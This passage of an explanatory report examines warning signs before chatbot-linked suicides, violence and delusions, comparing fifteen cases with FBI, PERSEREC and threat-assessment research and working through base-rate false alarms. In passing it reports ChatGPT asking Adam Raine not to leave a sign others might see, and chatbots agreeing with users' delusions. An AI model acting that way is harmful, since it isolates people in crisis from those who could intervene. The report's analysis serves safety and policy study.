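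Finally, the police may receive only part of the conversation. In Brazil, officers arrested a farmer after OpenAI reported that he had discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police. He spent 54 days in custody, then was released with an electronic tag and an order to keep away from the boy. Rijo reports that the man's lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI handed over only what the man had typed, not ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not tell whether he had proposed the killing or agreed to the chatbot's suggestion. OpenAI also has an interest in withholding replies that might embarrass it, so a rule on referrals should require both sides of the conversation.

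### Where the threshold should be

The arguments for privacy are strongest before any person has read the messages. Once trained reviewers have read a whole conversation and several believe the user may kill someone, much of the privacy is already gone, and the police can check things the reviewers cannot. The lack of a date or a named victim then seems a poor reason not to tell the police. It would have been reasonable to report Van Rootselaar based on what the reviewers apparently believed in June 2025, even though they could not have known what she would do.

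A flag alone is much weaker grounds for calling the police. An automated system cannot reliably distinguish a threat from a story. When a user's messages score high for self-harm, as Adam Raine's parents say their son's did, the company should turn to a clinician or a relative before armed officers. The choice would be easier if companies had better options between a ban and a police visit. For instance, they could refer a user to a crisis team that includes a mental health worker, where one exists.

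Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, wants the law to require companies to report violent threats. He told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are the people who make money from them. A legal duty would limit the influence of a company's public relations staff, but it could also push companies to report almost everything to protect themselves.

The results of the 200 referrals would help determine how low the threshold should be. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, with updates every six months, but has not committed to reporting how many referrals led to an arrest, led to treatment, or only frightened a family.

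## How far the signs could have served as warnings

OpenAI's reviewers had a written standard for deciding whether to report Jesse Van Rootselaar's messages to the police. Relatives, teachers and colleagues had only their own judgement, and most of them saw much less than the reviewers did. Whether they missed a real warning depends on how often people who show the same signs go on to do harm.

### Fifteen cases side by side

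The table covers cases with some account of what people around the user noticed. It leaves out anything they learned or did after a death.

| Case | What others saw | Who saw it | Before or after chatbot use began | Did they know about the chatbot? | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaswant Singh Chail | Low energy | Family | Undated | No | Nothing known |
| "Pierre", Belgium | Despair about the climate, new religious fervour, constant typing | Wife | Mostly before; typing after | Yes | Pressed him to see a psychiatrist a year before he died |
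| Sewell Setzer | Withdrawal, tiredness, lateness | Parents, school | After | Vaguely | Found a therapist, took his phone |
| J.F. | Weight loss, panic, violence | Parents | After | From the third phone search | Found therapists, replaced his phone |
| Juliana Peralta | Quieter and moodier | Mother | After | No | Booked a therapist |
| Thongbue Wongbandue | Confusion, packing for a trip | Wife, children | Decline before; packing after | No | Booked a dementia screening, called the police |
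| Adam Raine | Enough to prompt one difficult talk | Mother | After | As a homework helper | Talked to him |
| Zane Shamblin | Low mood, then silence | Parents, siblings | After | As a study tool | Sent the police to check on him |
| Sophie Rottenberg | Anxiety, poor sleep, an admission of suicidal thoughts | Parents | Unclear | No | Helped her find a therapist and doctors |
| Alex Taylor | Grief for a chatbot, then a threat to die | Father | Illness before; grief after | Yes | Called 911 twice |
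| Jacob Irwin | Grand claims, sleeplessness, aggression | Parents, sister | After | Yes | Took him to hospital |
| Allan Brooks | Grand claims, withdrawal, weaker work | Sons, brother, friends, colleagues | After | Some did | Brother confronted him |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg | Threats, drinking, suicide attempts, delusional videos | Police, friends, neighbours | Mostly before; videos after | Anyone who watched the videos | Arrested him; a friend tried to get him help |
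| Jonathan Gavalas | Sudden resignation, a remark that AI can be real | Father | After | Yes | Went to his house, too late |
| Jesse Van Rootselaar | Mental health crises, violent posts and messages | Police, strangers online, OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI did | Police visited; OpenAI banned the account |

Somebody noticed a sign in all fifteen cases, and in nine of them a relative brought in a clinician or the police, so inattention explains little. Most observers had not seen the conversations themselves. Brooks's friends saw screenshots, J.F.'s mother found his chats, OpenAI's employees read Van Rootselaar's, and Soelberg posted his online. In the other eleven cases, nobody but the user is known to have read the chats in time.

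The timing column shows whether a sign appeared after someone started using a chatbot, but the chatbot did not necessarily cause the sign. Shamblin had used ChatGPT for more than a year before his parents thought he seemed off, and Irwin had used it for work long before he talked to it about physics.

### What people noticed before shootings

The FBI's *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) is the most detailed study of what others saw before an attack. It began with 160 public shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2013, left out attacks that seemed spontaneous, and kept the 63 for which police files had enough information about the shooter's earlier life. Two researchers coded each file separately, and a third helped them settle disagreements. They counted a behaviour as concerning only if the file contained confirmation that it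 had made somebody uneasy.

Each shooter showed 4.7 such behaviours on average. The most common were signs of poor mental health (62%), trouble getting on with people (57%), leakage (56%) and disturbed thinking or communication (54%). Nearly half had been suicidal at some point before the attack. All of them either lived with somebody or had significant contact with other people.

The people closest to the shooters were the most likely to notice signs. Schoolmates noticed them in 11 of the 12 cases where the shooter was a student, and partners in 13 of the 15 where the shooter had one. Family members noticed signs in 68% of all cases, co-workers in 40% and police in 25%. People who knew the shooter online noticed them in only 10%, though many of these attacks happened before social media was widespread.

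When people were worried, they most often spoke to the shooter. Somebody did so in 83% of cases, and somebody told the police in 41%. In 54% of cases, at least one person who had noticed something did nothing. Brooks's brother and Alex Taylor's father also spoke directly to the person they were worried about, without success.

Silver and colleagues found no case in which a bystander reported leakage to the police. They suggest that people may have feared overreacting or not known what the police would do. But the study's 63 cases are all attacks that happened, so they would not include a plan that the police stopped after a classmate reported it.

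The study also has no comparison group of people who behaved in the same ways but attacked nobody. It warns readers not to use the behaviours as a checklist or as predictions. Much of the evidence presumably came from interviews after the shooting, so hindsight may have inflated it.

### What colleagues noticed before employees spied

Spies are a useful comparison because, like Chail, they have a strong reason to hide what they do. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a research office of the US Defense Department, has studied them for decades. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) used public sources to examine 83 people convicted of removing the department's material without permission. Most had passed it, or tried to pass it, to somebody abroad.

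In 32 of the 83 cases (39%), somebody noticed worrying or changed behaviour before the arrest, and in 23 of those 32, somebody reported it. Twenty-one of the offenders (25%) had talked about what they were doing with someone other than an accomplice or handler, most often a friend or colleague. These shares are probably too low, because public sources leave a lot out and rarely mention a colleague's private worries.

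People with security clearances have a duty to report concerns and an office to report them to. Brooks's colleagues in recruitment probably had neither. Even in secure workplaces, many people keep quiet. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, which draws on PERSEREC's research, lists reasons including loyalty, fear of retaliation, reluctance to get a colleague fired and the assumption that somebody else will report it. All of these would apply at least as strongly when a colleague seems to be losing touch with reality but has broken no rule.

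### Testing the warning behaviours

The FBI and PERSEREC studies can't show whether a sign separates dangerous people from harmless ones, because everyone in them had already done something harmful. But Almond and colleagues surveyed 257 people who had threatened violence, of whom 133 had gone on to commit or attempt it and 124 had not. They recruited participants through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and asked whether each had shown the eight warning behaviours in J. Reid Meloy's typology.

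| Warning behaviour | Violent (133) | Not violent (124) |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway (researching, planning or preparing an attack) | 68% | 19% |
| Fixation on a person or cause | 67% | 31% |
| Identification with attackers or warriors | 62% | 16% |
| Novel aggression (a first, unrelated act of violence) | 62% | 15% |
| Energy burst (more activity related to the target) | 65% | 17% |
| Leakage | 61% | 14% |
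| Last resort (growing desperation) | 61% | 19% |
| Direct threat to the target | 83% | 73% |

The violent group showed an average of 5.3 of the eight signs, and the others showed 2.1. Leakage was more than four times as common in the violent group, while the rate of direct threats to the target differed little between the groups. When the researchers analysed all eight signs together, the best predictors were pathway behaviour, energy burst and novel aggression, each associated with roughly three to four times the odds of violence.

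These figures are less reliable than they look. Participants described their own behaviour from memory, and someone who remembers hitting a person may also remember planning it. Violence could be as minor as a shove, though 24 people reported killing or trying to kill someone.

The typology nevertheless fits Chail well. He planned for months, fixed on the Queen and saw himself as a warrior from *Star Wars*. Hilliard records that he also practised with the crossbow. But an assessor would have needed the journal, the receipts and the chat log to recognise this pattern, and Chail's family had none of them.

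### Warning signs of suicide

Clinicians use different lists for suicide, and these fit more of the cases. A widely used one from the American Association of Suicidology starts with three signs that someone needs help at once: threatening suicide, looking for a way to do it, and talking or writing about death. The signs ranked below these are hopelessness, anger, recklessness, feeling trapped, heavier drinking or drug use, withdrawal, anxiety, changes in sleep, sharp changes in mood and a loss of purpose.

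Most of the signs parents saw in these cases belong to the less urgent group. Setzer withdrew and was tired, Peralta became moody, and Shamblin stopped answering his phone. The signs that call for help at once were mostly in the chats. Sophie Rottenberg is a partial exception, since she told her parents she had suicidal thoughts but understated their urgency.

A parent who sees three or four of the lower signs on such a list has good reason to book an appointment, as Peralta's mother did. If she had read what her daughter told the chatbot, she would have had reason to go to hospital that night.

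### Which signs are new

Withdrawal, falling performance at school or work, and conflict at home recur across the chatbot cases and were familiar warning signs long before chatbots. Lost sleep is also an old sign, but it seems to be more prominent in the chatbot cases. Silver and colleagues recorded it as a concern for only three of their 63 shooters, whereas Irwin, Setzer, Rottenberg and several of the patients in published case reports were sleeping badly. One reason may be that chatbots reply at any hour of the night, when few friends would. But many of these people were depressed or becoming psychotic, and both conditions disturb sleep on their own.

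Three signs do seem to be new:

- Attachment to a chatbot, such as calling it a spouse or grieving for it
- An extreme reaction to losing access, as when J.F. attacked his mother
- Citing the chatbot as proof of sanity or of a discovery, as Irwin, Brooks and Soelberg did

Attachment to a chatbot resembles fixation, which *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* defines as an increasingly pathological preoccupation with a person or a cause, accompanied by social and occupational decline. But in threat assessment, a fixation usually helps identify a possible target. An assessor could tell from Chail's fixation on the Queen whom he might attack, but not from his love for Sarai. A relative who discovers such an attachment learns that the person confides in a chatbot, which is a good reason to ask about the conversations but weak evidence of danger.

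Citing the chatbot as an authority is probably the more useful sign. It shows that the person has stopped testing a belief against other people, and a relative can hear it in conversation without looking at the person's phone. But plenty of people now settle arguments by asking a chatbot, and no study has measured how often harmless users cite one as an authority.

### Whether confiding in a chatbot replaces leakage

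Much of the worry about these cases comes down to an argument about leakage, which has five steps:

1. Many people who plan to harm themselves or others tell somebody first.
2. They do so largely because they want a listener.
3. A chatbot can be that listener.
4. People who confide in a chatbot therefore tell other people less.
5. The chatbot does not pass on what it learns.

If all five are true, fewer warnings will reach anyone who can act on them, which would be a serious loss. *An evaluation of completed and averted school shootings* found that leakage was significantly more common in averted cases than in completed ones, which suggests that people often learn of an attack through leakage in time to stop it.

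For attacks, the FBI's 56% and the higher figures for school shootings strongly support the claim that many people tell somebody. The claim about why they do so is weaker. Some people who leak want a confidant, but others boast, threaten or let something slip, and a private chat cannot satisfy those who want an audience. One shooter in the FBI's study talked to a petrol station clerk about killing a family, and he was almost certainly not looking for sympathy. *Fame Seeking Fixation and Leakage* (2026), from the American research organisation CNA, reports that offenders who sought fame or took inspiration from earlier attackers tended to leak less explicitly, for instance through an obsession with past mass shooters.

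Sarai may not have replaced any human listeners for Chail. He told only Sarai about his plan until the last minutes, but he had apparently confided in nobody before he had Replika either. Late disclosure also happened without chatbots. Robert Bowers, who attacked the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh in 2018, posted often on the social network Gab, but according to *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, only his final post, about a minute before he began, counted as leakage.

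Other users kept talking to people. Soelberg posted his chats publicly, Irwin gathered his family to explain his discovery, and J.F. sent a screenshot to a younger sibling. Van Rootselaar described violent interests to strangers on several sites as well as to ChatGPT. People with delusions often want to convince others, and a chatbot that agrees with them may make them more eager.

The best evidence for the argument comes from Adam Raine's chats, in which ChatGPT asked him not to leave a sign where others could see it and might have stopped him. That exchange supports the narrower claim that a chatbot can talk a person out of alerting others. Rottenberg's case fits the broader argument, though she eventually told her parents something.

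Often, some of what a person types to a chatbot does reach someone else. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Florida woman who wrote to Claude in September 2026 that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, staff reviewed them, and the company contacted the authorities, who arrested her. Her messages reached people who could check the threat, though the case doesn't show whether she would have carried it out.

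Her message arguably counted as leakage once Anthropic's reviewers read it, even under the strict definition in *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide*, a review of research on killings by partners. Under that definition, third parties who might disapprove must have been able to observe the behaviour while there was still time to intervene.

Mother Jones reports that more than 9 million people use ChatGPT through business plans, whose terms largely prevent OpenAI from reviewing their conversations. One threat assessment specialist described to the magazine half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots, most of which raised a risk of violence in corporate workplaces. If the employees in such cases were using company accounts, their colleagues and OpenAI might both be unaware of any warning signs.

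Some leakage therefore seems to have moved to chatbots rather than disappeared. People who are suicidal and ashamed are probably the most likely to confide in a chatbot instead of a person, while people with a grievance or a discovery often still tell others. Even when a company reads the messages, its reviewer is less able than a friend to judge a threat, because the reviewer usually doesn't know whether the person jokes like that or has just lost his job. Researchers could test the argument by comparing how often attackers leaked to other people before and after chatbots became common, or by comparing attackers who used chatbots with those who did not.

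### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good warning sign produces mostly false alarms when the thing it warns of is rare. Suppose that 1 user in 100,000 will commit a serious act of violence, that 90% of those users show a certain sign beforehand, and that 5% of everyone else shows it too. Among 100 million users, the numbers would be:

| | Show the sign | Do not show it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
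| Will act | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Will not act | 4,999,950 | 94,999,050 | 99,999,000 |
| Total | 5,000,850 | 94,999,150 | 100,000,000 |

About 5 million people show the sign and 900 of them will act, which is about 1 in 5,600. The same result comes from Bayes' rule, which gives the chance that somebody who shows the sign will act:

(0.00001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.9 + 0.99999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.00018

The sign is useful, since a user who shows it is about 18 times as likely to act as the average user. But if police visited every flagged user, they would visit thousands of harmless people for each dangerous one and still miss 100 of the 1,000 dangerous users.

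The starting rate of 1 in 100,000 is an assumption, but it matches the rate for espionage. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* counts over 200 convicted American spies since the Second World War among more than 20 million people with security clearances. It concludes that nobody can build a valid and reliable predictive model for complex events this rare.

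This problem can be easy to miss in results from a high-risk group. In the survey by Almond and colleagues, 81 of the 98 people who had leaked (83%) became violent, but so did half of the whole sample. If 1 person in 100,000 became violent, and people leaked at the same rates as in the survey (61% of those who became violent and 14% of those who did not), only about 1 leaker in 22,500 would become violent.

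Looking for a second sign helps. If it were as accurate as the sign in the example and occurred independently of it, about 1 in 310 people with both would act. But real signs tend to occur together. Most of the warning behaviours in the survey were correlated even among the nonviolent people, so a second sign would add less than this calculation implies.

A company could also make its test stricter. To catch 90% of dangerous users and be right about 1 in 10 of the users it flags, the test could wrongly flag only about 1 harmless user in 12,000. Outsiders cannot tell how close any company comes to that rate. Cheon and colleagues examined 27 public documents from six major American AI companies and found that none disclosed the specific facts that decide a referral. They also cite a legal analysis that found the companies' error rates were largely undisclosed.

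Families and friends are much better placed than companies to act on the signs. A company that screens all its users is looking for 1 person in 100,000, while Soelberg's friends already knew that he had attempted suicide, threatened people and lost his job. A relative also doesn't need to predict an attack to justify a doctor's appointment. Most people who stay up for three nights explaining a secret discovery will never hurt anyone, but nearly all of them need a doctor.

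### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. These groups overlap.

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the number with possible signs of psychosis or mania at about 560,000, and the number with signs of suicidal planning at 1.2 million. The estimate for strong attachment to the chatbot is also about 1.2 million, far more people than could plausibly be close to violence or suicide. Strong attachment is therefore weak evidence of danger when nothing else is wrong.

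The figures could be much too high or much too low. OpenAI calls them initial estimates and says small differences in measurement can change them a lot. It also says its system has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases, and compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. But a weekly figure leaves out everyone whose crisis came in another week, so the share of users affected over a year must be higher. It also leaves out people who hide their thoughts even from ChatGPT.

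Anthropic's study of Claude conversations in December 2025 found severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality in 0.076% of them. This figure is not comparable to OpenAI's 0.07%, because Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted people. A conversation can also distort somebody's sense of reality when they show no sign of psychosis.

Suicide is much more common than mass violence, so signs of it are more informative. Worldwide, roughly 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 1,400 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide in an average week. Even if all of them had shown signs of suicidal planning to ChatGPT that week, they would be only about 1 in 870 of the 1.2 million users who showed such signs. Many of the others would still be in serious distress, and some would attempt suicide or die by it later.

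The right response depends heavily on how much harm a mistake would do. Showing a helpline number to 870 people to reach one who would otherwise die does little harm, and most of the other 869 might benefit from it too. Sending armed officers to all of them would be dangerous and would probably discourage many people from confiding. The risk of messaging a relative or a chosen contact is somewhere in between.

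### The cases nobody counts

All the named cases became public through a lawsuit, a criminal trial or a reporter. First, someone usually had to be harmed, someone else had to find the chats, and a lawyer or journalist had to think the case worth pursuing. Each step excludes some kinds of cases more than others.

Users who showed similar signs but came to no harm are the largest group missing from the evidence. Some people surely fall in love with a chatbot, lose sleep over it and neglect their work for a month, then get bored and stop. Their families have no reason to sue. Nobody has counted these users, so it is impossible to say whether signs like Setzer's precede a death in one in a hundred teenagers who show them or one in a million.

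Cases that ended well because somebody stepped in are also hard to find. If a sister took her brother's phone, read the chats and drove him to a clinic, the story probably stayed in the family. Known cases therefore probably make relatives look less effective than they are. The finding that leakage is more common in averted school shootings than in completed ones shows how misleading it can be to study only the failures.

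Some deaths are also missing from the known cases. Nobody found Rottenberg's chats for five months, and Peralta's mother took even longer to learn what her daughter's chats contained. Other families have presumably never looked, or could not unlock the phone. The known cases may therefore be only a small part of those involving a chatbot.

Lawyers narrow the sample further because they need a defendant who did something wrong. If a chatbot had firmly discouraged suicide every time, the user's family would have a weak case, even if they had seen the same signs. Court cases therefore overstate how often users who die had a chatbot that encouraged harm, and they can't show whether such encouragement made the signs easier or harder to see.

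A chatbot company could fill much of this gap. It could randomly sample users who showed a particular sign and similar users who did not, then have independent researchers compare deaths, hospital stays and arrests in the two groups a year later. The study would be slow and expensive because the researchers would need access to health and court records and strict protection for users' privacy, but it would replace the invented 90% and 5% with measured rates.
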